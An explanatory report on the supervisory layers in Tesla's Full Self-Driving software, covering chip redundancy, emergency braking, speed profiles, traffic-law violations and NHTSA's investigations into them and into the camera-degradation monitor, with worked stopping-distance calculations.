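By late 2023 the software team had apparently chosen to use the second chip for extra computing power. Green told Electrek that if either chip in an HW3 car failed, FSD could still draw the scene on the screen but could no longer drive. In 2019 Musk had said of the same computer, "Any part of this could fail, and the car will keep driving." If each chip runs networks that the other does not, the computer also no longer produces two complete plans to compare. So the 2019 description of the safety check probably stopped applying to these cars just as the end-to-end network arrived.

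This is tolerable when an attentive driver can take over if FSD stops working. A car without such a driver would need another way to stop safely.

HW3 cars, which Tesla built between 2019 and 2023, now get a reduced version of FSD called V14 Lite. InsideEVs reports that the HW3 computer has half the memory of its successor and about an eighth of the memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data. Some owners say the computer has reached 102°C since the update. Heat like that can make computing faults more likely, and a working comparison of the chips' outputs would catch such faults. Tesla has not said whether V14 Lite is small enough for each chip to run a full copy.

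The successor, called Hardware 4 or AI4, also has two chips. According to Armstrong's *Tesla's Hardware 4*, Greentheonly identified the two-chip version in firmware samples. Tesla highlighted the hardware's redundancy in a post on X that BASENOR's *Tesla AI4 Chip Explained* dates to 20 February 2026. The two computers run the same tasks, continually check each other's results, and take over from each other after an error, according to TeslaMagz's *Tesla AI4 brings two parallel brains to self-driving and Optimus*.

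Four months later, Elluswamy said that Tesla also uses the pair for "higher levels of intelligence" when both chips are healthy. The two statements are compatible if both chips run the networks essential for driving and divide the rest between them, but Tesla has not said that they do. It is also not publicly known whether AI4 still has a lockstep processor with final control over the actuators. WikiChip's account describes the 2019 chip, so applying it to a 2026 Tesla is guesswork.

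Tesla keeps changing the hardware, too. Electrek's *Tesla announces HW4 Plus with doubled memory* (2026) reports that AI4.5, a version that appeared in January 2026 without a formal announcement from Tesla, seems to have three chips. Musk has since announced another version, AI4 Plus, with 32 gigabytes of memory per chip instead of 16, for a total of 64. The extra memory could let each chip hold a complete copy of a large network. Tesla could also use it to run a network too big for one chip, roughly as it did with HW3.

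### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking is the best-known function in a Tesla that might act as a check on the driving network. It brakes without waiting for the driver when the car is about to hit something. It also works when a person is driving, so it cannot simply be part of FSD's driving plan.

A basic system of this kind estimates the time to collision by dividing the distance to the obstacle by the speed at which the car is closing in on it. It brakes when that time falls below a threshold, T. For a stationary obstacle and a car at speed v, braking therefore starts at a distance of vT. The stopping distance is v²/2a, as before, so the car stops in time only if

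v²/2a ≤ vT, or v ≤ 2aT

With a threshold of one second and the braking rate used earlier, 8 metres per second squared, the car can avoid a collision from speeds up to 16 metres per second, or about 58 km/h. At 72 km/h it starts braking 20 metres from the obstacle but needs 25 to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 32 km/h, a far less violent crash than one without braking. These numbers are illustrative, and Tesla's real thresholds may vary with speed.

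A runtime-assurance checker would have braked at 25 metres, while the car could still stop. Designers of emergency braking often accept a later intervention because braking hard for a false alarm can cause a rear-end collision, and because whoever is driving may still be able to steer round the obstacle. Emergency braking is a last resort and does not guarantee that the car will stay within a safe limit.

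Emergency braking seems to remain active under FSD, since Tesla's evidence for European regulators includes some activations under FSD, though fewer than in manual driving. It is less clear what happens when emergency braking and the driving network disagree. *Tesla FSD Perception* asserts that emergency braking overrides the network, works from 3 to 124 miles per hour, and brakes without steering. It cites no Tesla document for the override, which would make emergency braking a supervisory layer over FSD rather than just another feature of the car.

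Emergency braking's independence from FSD is also doubtful. In 2019, according to WikiChip, Tesla's computer took in readings from a radar and 12 ultrasonic sensors as well as the cameras. A radar can detect a lorry that a camera has missed in glare. Tesla later stopped fitting both kinds of sensor, so in most newer cars emergency braking has to rely on the cameras that FSD uses. Tesla hasn't said whether emergency braking has its own network for detecting obstacles in the camera images or shares one with FSD.

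This makes it hard to interpret Tesla's figure of 74–84% fewer emergency braking activations under FSD. FSD may keep the car out of situations that call for emergency braking, which is how Tesla presents the figure. But if the two functions rely on the same perception, some obstacles that FSD misses will not trigger emergency braking either, which would also lower the count. To distinguish between these explanations, a regulator would need to know how often cars using FSD hit something ahead without emergency braking activating.

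Emergency braking also covers only some of the ways a driving network can go wrong. If FSD turns left through a red light, there is nothing to brake for while the junction is empty, and once a crossing car enters the Tesla's path, there may be very little time to brake. Emergency braking also could not have helped the two Model 3s that were hit after stopping in live freeway lanes in October 2025, because they were already stationary.

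## Who or what sets the car's speed?

A speed limiter is about the simplest supervisory layer a car could have. It compares the car's speed with a single limit, and the driver can see on the dashboard whether it works. FSD drivers used to be able to set that limit. In October 2025, with version 14, Tesla began replacing the setting with a choice of named driving styles, and the software now determines the speed.

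### From a maximum speed to named profiles

The driving styles are older than the end-to-end network. FSD Beta 10.3 offered Chill, Average and Assertive, which controlled behavior such as following distance and how often the car changed lanes to go faster, according to InsideEVs. Average and Assertive also allowed illegal rolling stops. Version 12.5.6 renamed the styles Chill, Standard and Hurry, according to Tesla Oracle's *FSD 12.5.6*. It also added a separate setting, Max Speed Offset, for the percentage by which FSD could exceed the detected speed limit to keep up with traffic. With an offset of 10%, the car could go up to 55 mph on a road with a 50 mph limit.

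In the owner's manual for older Model S cars, Tesla's chapter *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes a maximum speed that the software sets from the detected speed limit, the profile and other factors such as surrounding traffic. The driver can raise or lower this maximum with a scroll wheel. Tesla explains that it "limits how fast Model S drives" but "does not determine how quickly" FSD drives the car.

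In version 14 the scroll wheel changes the profile instead. HW3 cars have been getting the same change in V14 Lite, whose notes from 20 October 2026 appear in Tessie's *2026.38.5.10 release notes & statistics*.

Many owners want the old maximum-speed setting back. Elluswamy has called it an "anti pattern", engineers' slang for a tempting but bad solution, and Tesla has no plans to restore it, according to a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026). Tesla would rather train FSD to suit the preferences of the people in the car. Tesla has a point, because a driver who sets a maximum for the motorway may forget to lower it in the next town. But the owners' complaint is also reasonable. They pay the speeding fines, and training FSD to suit their preferences doesn't give them a limit they can rely on. Some also say they often take over because FSD is driving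 at the wrong speed.

### The five profiles

The Model 3 edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, as it stood in August 2026, describes five profiles:

| Profile | Tesla's description |
|---|---|
| Sloth | "drives at or below the speed limit" |
| Chill | "drives in slower lanes and makes minimal lane changes" |
| Standard | "drives at normal speed, and adjusts speed to match the flow of traffic" |
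| Hurry | "drives faster and makes more frequent lane changes" |
| Mad Max | "drives more quickly than in the Hurry profile, with more frequent lane changes" |

Tesla states a connection to the speed limit only for Sloth. It defines Mad Max by comparison with Hurry, but doesn't say what Hurry is faster than.

The default profile is Sloth, but the car remembers any other choice for the next drive. Sloth arrived with version 14.1 and Mad Max with 14.1.2, but Tesla did not define all the profiles in the manual until around January 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026). The available profiles may vary by country. The Driven, an Australian news site, listed every profile except Mad Max when it tried version 14 in June 2026.

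Besides the profile, Tesla lists navigation data, the speed of other vehicles, posted limits and "historical data from other Tesla vehicles" as factors that determine the car's speed. If that history includes how fast Teslas usually go on a given road, it will include a lot of speeding.

### The 85 mph limit

A driver can switch FSD on at any speed below 85 mph (which Tesla rounds to 140 km/h), the only absolute speed Tesla gives in the manual.

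This restricts when FSD can start, but may not cap its speed once it is on. Tesla separately lists events that switch FSD off, such as an open door, an unfastened seat belt or a driver who ignores repeated warnings. Going faster than 85 mph isn't on the list, so the manual doesn't settle whether FSD would accelerate past 85 by itself, or stay on if the driver used the accelerator to go faster.

(Automatic emergency braking is on the list. So when emergency braking acts, FSD gives up control, which answers part of the question of what happens when the two disagree.)

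Even a firm cap at 85 mph would only matter on fast roads, because on a 35 mph street it would allow the car to go 50 mph over the limit.

### Is a profile an input or a cap?

Engineers could build a speed profile in two quite different ways.

Tesla could make the driver's choice of speed profile an input to the driving network. Each training example would carry a label such as "Chill" or "Hurry", and the network would learn to drive differently for each one. In the car, the network would receive the driver's choice along with the camera images. This technique, called conditioning, would make the car tend to drive faster or slower, but nothing outside the network would enforce a speed.

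They could also cap the network's output. Elluswamy says the network produces steering and acceleration commands, so a speed cap would have to work by limiting acceleration, for instance with

a = min(a_net, k(v_max − v))

Here a_net is the acceleration the network outputs, v is the car's speed, v_max is the highest speed the profile allows, and k sets how strongly the cap acts. Well below v_max, the second term is large, so a_net applies unchanged. At v_max the second term is zero, so the car can't speed up, and above v_max it is negative, so the car slows down. This cap would be a supervisory layer, but it would only limit speed.

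Tesla has not published the mechanism. The evidence suggests that a profile does both.

The best evidence that the profile is an input to the network is that it affects lane changes. A cap on speed can't make a car change lanes more often, so the profile must also reach whatever decides when to change lanes, which by Elluswamy's account is the network. Profiles also behave differently from one software update to the next, IT之家 reports. Some owners find Standard too fast, while others have seen Mad Max drive below the limit. Such variation would be expected if much of a profile's behaviour came from a network that Tesla keeps retraining, but Tesla could also be adjusting a table of speeds.

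Tesla wrote in its release notes for version 14, "The more assertive the profile, the higher the max speed." This suggests that some kind of speed cap still exists and that the driver has only lost direct control of it. But Tesla could also be loosely describing how fast the network has learned to drive under each profile.

A Teslarati writer who tested version 14.2.1 found that Hurry seemed to go no more than 10 mph over the limit on highways, and that switching from Mad Max to Hurry made the car brake abruptly. A cap at a round number looks more like a programmer's choice than something a network would learn from thousands of human drivers. The braking also fits the formula. If v_max drops by 10 mph (4.5 metres per second) and k is 0.5 per second, a car travelling at the old maximum starts braking at about 2.2 metres per second squared, which the people inside would notice. However, a network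 that suddenly received a different label might brake just as hard, and these were one person's impressions of one version.

### One road, two profiles

Suppose two Teslas are driving on a highway with a 65 mph limit and little traffic, one in Sloth and the other in Mad Max.

A car in Sloth should do at most 65 mph. Tesla gives no figure for Mad Max, but it should be faster than Hurry, which the Teslarati writer estimates would do about 75 mph. If Mad Max does 80 mph, a car using it would cover ten miles about 1 minute and 44 seconds faster than a car in Sloth doing 65 mph.

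Now suppose something is lying in the road, FSD does not react, and the driver has to brake. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs a distance of

d = 1.5v + v²/2a

The car in Sloth needs about 96 metres to stop, and the car in Mad Max needs about 134 metres. At the point where the Sloth car has stopped, the Mad Max car is still going about 55 mph. A faster profile therefore also weakens the driver as a supervisory layer, because the driver has to notice the same mistake from further away.

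In heavy traffic moving at 50 mph, both cars would probably drive at about 50, and the main difference would be how often they changed lanes.

### Do posted limits bind?

Tesla says FSD is not bound by posted limits in most profiles. The speed it chooses "may differ from the speed limit," according to the version 14 notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.4.5*.

Nedelea reports that version 15 can slow the car for a speed camera, and that it stops doing so at a particular camera after the driver overrides it there twice. This feature suggests that speed limits do not bind the car, because a car that always kept to the limit would not need to slow for cameras.

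Sloth comes closest to a binding limit. Tesla's American manual for the Model S describes it more strictly than the Model 3 edition does, as driving "under" the limit. But the car sometimes gets the limit wrong. *Tesla now says it needs its own maps for FSD* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla is now building its own maps, partly to fix FSD's problems with speed limits. Musk had for years called self-driving that depends on maps brittle.

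FSD has had trouble with changes in the speed limit for some time. When Tesla recalled FSD Beta in 2023, the improvements it promised in *Over-the-Air (OTA) recall* included adjusting the car's speed earlier when entering certain speed zones.

School zones are particularly hard because the lower limit often applies only at certain hours or while lights are flashing. Suppose the software caps the car's speed at 10% above the limit it detects, and the limit on a 35 mph road drops to 20 mph outside a school. The cap should then fall to 22 mph, but if the software misses the flashing lights, the cap stays at 38.5 mph, which would let the car pass the school at nearly twice the legal limit.

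### The school-zone petition

The driver of a private car should notice a school zone and slow down, but a robotaxi passenger has no such duty and may have no pedals. On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis exceed posted limits in active school zones while driving themselves. The agency opened a review, DP26010, on 9 October.

The evidence so far is thin. NHTSA (2026) counts four incidents, but three of them are the social media videos linked in the petition, and the fourth may be the petition itself. None involved a crash or an injury. The agency's estimate of 1,000 affected vehicles may also overstate how many are on the road. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that, as of June, volunteers who track the fleet had counted only a few dozen active cars in Austin, Dallas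 and Houston. Lambert suspects that NHTSA counted every vehicle Tesla had registered for the service in Texas, whether or not it was carrying passengers.

The allegation is still plausible. Lambert notes that videos from the Austin service's launch in June 2025 showed robotaxis going over the speed limit. In November 2026, Tesla promised that version 15 of FSD would choose more appropriate speeds in school zones, which suggests that it saw room for improvement in its customers' cars. Tesla did not link that change to the petition.

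The petition could also reveal how Tesla controls speed, if NHTSA asks for the car's speed in each video, the limit the software had detected and any maximum it was applying. If the car missed the school-zone limit, perception failed, and a cap based on the detected limit would not have helped. If it detected the limit and exceeded it anyway, either nothing was enforcing the limit or Tesla had set the software to allow some speeding. The last possibility would be the most awkward for Tesla, because it can't say that a driver chose a robotaxi's speed profile.

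NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to deny the petition or grant it, which would open a formal defect investigation.

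## Does a fixed rule stop the car from breaking traffic law?

Nobody outside Tesla has found a fixed rule that stops FSD from running a red light or entering a road the wrong way. NHTSA has collected dozens of reports of cars that did these things, so if such a rule exists, it failed in those cases. Before switching to the end-to-end neural network, Tesla wrote rules about traffic law, including one that set the conditions under which the car would break the law.

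### The rolling stop

In October 2020 Tesla gave its early FSD Beta testers a function called "rolling stop", which let the car pass through an all-way stop (a junction where every road has a stop sign) without halting. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which covers the recall of 53,822 cars, lists seven conditions for it. The driver had to have enabled the function in the FSD profile settings. The car had to be approaching an all-way stop, at less than 5.6 mph and with sufficient visibility, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The software also had to detect no relevant moving cars nearby, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

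This is an example of a rule that can be inspected. The odd-looking speed of 5.6 mph is 2.5 metres per second, a round number that a programmer probably chose. Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the function, decided on 20 January to recall the cars, and disabled the function with a software update. Tesla could say which version had introduced the behaviour and which would end it. It knew of no crashes that the function had caused.

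Switching off the function did not guarantee complete stops, however. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with FSD Beta. NHTSA (2023) said the system might enter a junction with a stop sign without stopping completely, drive straight on from a turn-only lane, or enter a junction on a steady yellow light without due caution. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) refers more delicately to "the perceived duration of the vehicle's static position" at certain stop signs. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and reported no cause. It promised an update that would "improve" how the car handled these situations, but it did not list any conditions or name a function to disable.

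FSD Beta still relied heavily on hand-written planning code at the time, so the difference between the two recalls is not simply hand-written code versus learned behaviour. A large program can produce a bad manoeuvre that no single line specifies, though engineers can at least search the code for the cause.

### Learning from people who don't stop

Musk's livestreamed drive in August 2023 showed the problem with learning traffic law from human drivers. At one stop sign, the Model S slowed and drove over the painted marker without stopping. Kothari reports that Elluswamy, who was in the car, said Tesla's data showed only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. A network that imitated those people faithfully would make a complete stop at about one stop sign in 200.

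Kothari's account doesn't explain how the special stop-sign training that Musk mentioned on the drive worked. One method would be to give extra weight to examples in which the driver stopped. If a fraction p of the examples are complete stops, and each counts w times as much as a rolling stop, then complete stops make up this share of what the network learns from:

pw / (pw + 1 − p)

With p = 0.005, w has to be almost 20,000 for the share to reach 99%. Tesla could more easily discard the rolling stops or reward the network for stopping. All of these methods make complete stops more common but don't guarantee them. A car that stopped properly 99% of the time and came to ten stop signs a day would still roll through one every ten days on average.

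A fatal crash in New Jersey shows how hard it is for outsiders to check the results of Tesla's training. On 6 July 2025, a 2019 Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign in Buena Vista Township, hit a Honda Civic and killed its 82-year-old driver. In *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, Lambert (2026) matched the crash to a federal report in which Tesla listed driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". The public record doesn't show whether the system was FSD or the simpler Autopilot, so the crash may not be evidence of how well Tesla trained the FSD network.

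### The federal investigation

NHTSA opened investigation PE25012 into traffic violations under FSD on 7 October 2025. The agency had linked 58 incidents to the software, including 14 crashes. Ten of the incidents caused a total of 23 injuries, and none caused a death. The investigation covers all of the estimated 2.88 million cars equipped with the software.

NHTSA found two main patterns. In one, the car entered a junction against a red light. This accounted for 18 complaints, one media report and six crash reports, and four of the crashes caused injuries. In at least some of these incidents, the car appears to have stopped completely before driving into the junction.

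In the other pattern, the car entered or tried to enter lanes for oncoming traffic. NHTSA had 18 complaints, two crash reports and two media reports about cars that did so around a turn, crossed a double yellow line, or tried to turn into a road despite wrong-way signs. It also listed six complaints, four crash reports and one media report about cars that went straight from turn-only lanes or turned from lanes meant for going straight. In the 2023 recall, Tesla had promised to improve how the system handled some turn-only lanes.

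By 3 December 2025 the total had reached 80: 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Complaints accounted for most of the growth, and news of the investigation may have prompted some of them. The total is a poor measure of how often FSD breaks the law, because many drivers who catch a mistake never report it and some complaints may be wrong. NHTSA asked Tesla how many miles its customers had driven with FSD engaged each month, to put the incidents in proportion.

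NHTSA's definition of the alleged defect includes violations at railway crossings. In August 2026, a driver said that a Tesla running version 14.3.7 had failed to stop at an active crossing and nearly driven into a train (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*). This is one driver's account, but Tesla released that version well after the investigation began.

### What Tesla has answered

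Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. A week earlier, the company asked for five more weeks to answer every question except the first, which was about how many cars it had made. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records the reasons. Two weeks of the original period had overlapped with holidays, and Tesla was answering two other large NHTSA requests at the same time. It also had 8,313 records left to review by hand, at about 300 a day.

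The 8,313 records came from a keyword search that, according to Tesla, returned many items unrelated to traffic violations. Tesla expected to process ten relevant incidents a week, so 80 would take eight weeks.

NHTSA agreed to the delay. In a second memo with the same title, it gave Tesla until 9 March to supply video and vehicle data. A third memo gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its tests and software changes. Tesla and NHTSA agreed that both answers will cover only FSD (Supervised), so they may omit what Tesla changed in FSD Beta after the two recalls.

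Tesla has so far publicly given these reasons for delay, but no known reply on the substance of the investigation. The company did not immediately respond to a request for comment when the investigation opened, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Faces Another Federal Safety Probe* (2025). As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have closed the case, obtained a recall or moved to an Engineering Analysis. Electrek reported that NHTSA moved a separate investigation, into FSD in poor visibility, to an Engineering Analysis in March while this one continued.

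### The junction in Joppa

Several of the incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA looked into them with the Maryland Transportation Authority and the State Police, and concluded that the problem "may be repeatable". NHTSA says it "understands that Tesla has since taken action to address the issue at this intersection", but doesn't say what the action was.

Several mistakes by the software at one junction suggest a local cause, such as an awkwardly positioned signal, a light meant for a neighbouring lane, or a map error. Random mistakes would probably have been scattered over many junctions. Tesla could have responded in at least three ways, with very different implications for supervision.

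Tesla could have corrected the map. Elluswamy includes maps among the network's inputs, so a wrongly drawn lane could mislead the network. A correction would give the network better information without adding anything that could overrule it. The correction would help only in Joppa, unless Tesla found the same error elsewhere.

A local rule would be more revealing. If Tesla had written code that forced cars to stop at this junction whenever the light was red, that code would be a supervisory layer, and it would show that Tesla can impose hand-written rules on the network at chosen places. The code would still need the colour of the light as an input. But Tesla could also have avoided the problem by having the navigation software send cars by another road, which wouldn't require anything to veto the network.

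Tesla could instead have retrained the network with recordings from Joppa and similar junctions. This would fit best with the methods Elluswamy described in his talks. Retraining could also improve driving at other junctions, but if the network made the same mistake again, nothing new would stop the car from acting on it.

The only public evidence for any one of the three over the others is a slight hint in NHTSA's wording. "At this intersection" sounds more like a local fix than retraining, which would affect driving everywhere, but it could equally describe where the problem had occurred.

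Tesla's answers should settle the matter if NHTSA publishes them. NHTSA asked for the software and map versions in use at each incident, and for the date and a detailed description of every relevant change. If the failures in Joppa stopped after a map update, with the driving software unchanged, Tesla probably corrected the map or stored a local rule in it.

### Do the violations rule out a veto?

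The reports are not quite enough to show that nothing in the car can override the network at a red light.

Let p be the fraction of red lights at which the network wrongly decides to go, and q the fraction of those mistakes that a checker fails to stop. Without a checker, q is 1. The car runs a fraction pq of red lights, so someone counting violations can estimate pq but not p or q separately. For example, a network that makes this mistake at one red light in a million, with no checker, produces as many violations as a network that makes it at one in 10,000 with a checker that stops 99% of its mistakes.

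The value of q depends heavily on where the checker gets its information. If it gets the colour of the light from the driving network, it will nearly always fail when the network misreads the light, so q will be close to 1. The car will then run red lights almost as often as if it had no checker. Repeated violations therefore show that no veto worked in those cases, but Tesla may still have built one.

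A violation is stronger evidence against a fixed rule if the car's screen shows a red light and the car drives on anyway, because some part of the software detected the light and no checker acted on it. NHTSA's summary does not report how often the display was correct when the car broke the law.

The cars that stopped before going through a red light had probably recognised it, since they would otherwise have had little reason to stop. They may then have mistaken another lane's green light for their own. Or the network may have learned from drivers who stop at a red light and then turn right, which is legal at most American junctions, and wrongly applied this to going straight ahead.

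A checker would also have had plenty of time to act in these cases. A car that pulls away at 2 metres per second squared has travelled one metre after one second and is moving at 2 metres per second. If the checker intervenes then, takes half a second to act and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the car stops about 2.3 metres from where it started, usually short of the crossing traffic. These incidents are therefore strong evidence against there being a checker with its own accurate view of the light, but not against there being one that shared the network's mistake.

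"Never enter on red" would be a poor rule without exceptions for legal right turns and for a police officer waving traffic through. Like the seven conditions for a rolling stop, each exception would depend on the software seeing the scene correctly.

### When the map and the cameras disagree

One-way streets suit a fixed rule better. Their direction rarely changes, so the car could look it up in a map and refuse any path that goes against it, even if the cameras had missed the signs. When FSD tries to turn the wrong way into a one-way street, it probably has no such rule, has an incorrect map, or has misjudged its position. NHTSA's summary doesn't separate these wrong-way turns from cases in which a car crossed into oncoming lanes on an ordinary road. A ban on crossing the centre line would be harder to justify, because crossing it is sometimes the better choice, as in Elluswamy's puddle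 example.

A map is less useful at traffic lights because it can show that a junction has a light, but not whether the light is red. By comparing the map with the camera images, the car could detect a light that the cameras had missed and slow down as a precaution, but it could not detect that the software had read a red light as green.

NHTSA asked Tesla how FSD handles conflicts between map data and what the system detects. For every crash, it also asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline should show how the software identified the signals, signs and lane markings, whether it identified them correctly, whether the map data differed, and what actions the software had planned. With that information, an investigator could tell whether a car ran a red light because the software misidentified the light or despite identifying it correctly.

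NHTSA also asked about conflicts between what the car shows the driver and what it plans to do, and about how Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control works. If that feature still runs as separate code under FSD, it would be a natural place for a rule about red lights. NHTSA includes the feature in the system under investigation, but its letter does not establish whether the feature is separate from the driving network.

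NHTSA also asked Tesla to list every alert that FSD gives when it "takes an action that may violate a traffic safety law", and how long after detection the alert comes. This question could be the most informative of all, because software must recognise a violation before it can warn the driver, and if it recognises the violation early enough, it could also brake. Some drivers complained that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do at a red light. Either the software had not recognised the violation, or it had and Tesla had not connected that detection to an alert.

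## How does the car detect that its cameras cannot see well enough?

FSD's degradation detection system, as NHTSA calls it, is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras' view and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA has reviewed, it either failed to detect the problem or warned the driver only immediately before impact. The system is the best documented monitor in FSD, mainly because NHTSA has been investigating it since October 2024. Tesla has explained very little about how it works.

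### A monitor for cars without radar

Teslas had a front-facing radar as well as cameras until May 2021, when Tesla removed the radar and called the camera-only system Tesla Vision, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). A radar sends out radio waves and detects their echoes, so sun glare doesn't affect it, and fog and dust affect it much less than they affect a camera. Tesla's engineers reportedly warned Musk that cameras blinded by rain or sun could cause crashes, but he overruled them.

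NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records that Tesla developed the degradation detection system as part of this change and sent it to new and existing cars in a software update. The system is therefore more than two years older than version 12. Tesla has not said whether it rebuilt the system when it began using the end-to-end network for driving.

NHTSA is interested in conditions that the car cannot counter by itself. In its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), it noted that wipers can deal with general rain and headlights with darkness. Glare, fog and airborne dust are harder to deal with.

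Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes another problem, in which condensation forms inside a camera's housing and the software sometimes fails to detect it. Unlike fog on the road, this condensation is not visible to drivers unless they open the camera feeds, so they otherwise depend on an alert to learn about it.

### From a poor view to a warning

If a Tesla using FSD comes over a hill into low sun, the glare reduces what its cameras can record. The software has to recognise this, alert the driver, and then either keep driving or hand over control. Most of what is known about these steps comes from the questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter the agency sent to Tesla on 2 July 2026.

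| Step | What is public | What NHTSA asked Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| The view gets worse | Musk says glare does not blind the cameras | How far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare |
| The software detects it | No known explanation from Tesla | The logic, the thresholds and the delay before detection |
| The driver gets an alert | An "FSD Degraded" alert exists, and Tesla made it less prominent in 2024 | What triggers each alert, how long it takes, and whether the driver can swipe it away |
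| The car drives on or hands over | No known rule from Tesla | Which conditions lead to which outcome, and whether the car slows down first |

NHTSA suggests that the software might detect a poor view by monitoring the state of the sensors or by using confidence scores, which are a network's estimates of how likely its outputs are to be right. Confidence scores can miss a poor view because a network can give a wrong output a high score.

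A detector that is too sensitive would raise so many false alarms that many drivers would learn to ignore them. Suppose the view is poor in 10 of every 10,000 minutes of driving, and the detector catches 9 of those 10 but also raises a false alarm in 1% of the clear minutes. Drivers would get about 100 false alarms for every 9 real ones. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more real cases. NHTSA asked Tesla for its thresholds and its counts of false alarms and missed cases.

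False alarms may also explain why Tesla made the alert less prominent. In 2024 it changed the colour of "FSD Degraded" from red to yellow and removed the chime. Without the chime, a driver who is looking at the road may not notice the yellow message on the screen. NHTSA asked Tesla why it made the changes and whether it had studied how they affected drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene.

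The software may also register a poor view without alerting the driver. In both letters, NHTSA asked how many "non-driver facing" alerts the car had generated before each crash. If a car logged such an alert well before impact, its software detected the problem and the failure was in not warning the driver.

The last step determines how much authority the monitor has. If it only displays a message, the network keeps driving with a poor view until the driver acts, but if it switches FSD off at once, nobody may be steering the car for a second or two. It would be better to alert the driver, slow down and then hand over. NHTSA asked Tesla about the delay between alert and disengagement, and about any braking or steering that accompanies it. It also asked how Tesla had reduced "false positive braking or slowdown events" related to poor visibility, which suggests that the car sometimes slows when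 it detects poor visibility. Whether the monitor or the driving network triggers this slowing is not public.

Drivers can decide that the weather is too bad for FSD without waiting for an alert. But NHTSA wrote in 2024 that they seemed not to know they were responsible for choosing the operational design domain, which here means deciding whether the weather is good enough for FSD. Tesla's advertising may have added to the confusion. Tesla posted on X that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video describing FSD as struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA asked Tesla whether each statement is accurate.

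### Nine crashes

NHTSA opened its investigation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the Tesla killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) estimated that about 2.4 million cars had Full Self-Driving.

At that stage the agency was investigating both how FSD drove and how it monitored itself. The agency defined the alleged defect as a failure to "fully detect or respond appropriately to" reduced visibility. By March 2026 it had narrowed this to the degradation detection system failing to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. Under the newer definition, a car that can't see through fog doesn't have the alleged defect if it warns its driver in time.

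On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an Engineering Analysis, EA26002. The opening notice, NHTSA's second document titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars, including 2025 and 2026 models. By then NHTSA had counted nine crashes and still one death, and was looking into six more recent incidents that might be related.

Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. The timing suggests that the crash prompted the update, though NHTSA reports only the dates. Customers first received version 12 in January 2024, so the car was probably running older software with hand-written planning code. If so, the crash is evidence about the monitor but not about the end-to-end network.

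Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which the monitor did not detect a degraded state or did not alert the driver early enough. In each of these crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla told NHTSA that its update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars. This is a modest claim, since an alert that came half a second earlier would count as an effect. Tesla apparently made no such claim about the other six. NHTSA said its concerns applied to the monitor "both as originally deployed and later updated". In March, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

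Nine crashes can't show how often the monitor fails, because when it warns a driver in time and the driver slows down, there is no crash to report. Some failures are probably missing from the record too. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all the relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. A crash in which the monitor didn't detect the poor visibility could be especially hard to find, because the car's log might not show that visibility was poor.

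### How much warning does a driver need?

Suppose a Tesla is travelling at 60 mph (26.8 metres per second) towards a stationary lorry that FSD has not detected, and an alert appears. As in the earlier comparison of speed profiles, the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared.

| Warning before impact | Distance covered at 60 mph in that time | What happens |
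|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 27 metres | The car hits the lorry at 60 mph, before the driver has reacted |
| 3 seconds | 80 metres | The car hits the lorry at about 19 mph |
| 5 seconds | 134 metres | The car stops about 49 metres short |

For a reaction time r, a speed v and a braking rate a, the shortest warning that lets the driver stop in time is

T = r + v/2a

Here that comes to about 3.2 seconds. An alert "immediately before" a crash, as NHTSA puts it, is little use at this speed.

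The example's 1.5-second reaction time is optimistic, because the alert warns the driver that FSD has trouble seeing but doesn't show where the lorry is. A driver who was not watching the road would need longer to understand the situation. If the driver takes 2.5 seconds to react, the car with three seconds' warning hits the lorry at about 50 mph. But a lorry moving in the same direction would leave the driver more time.

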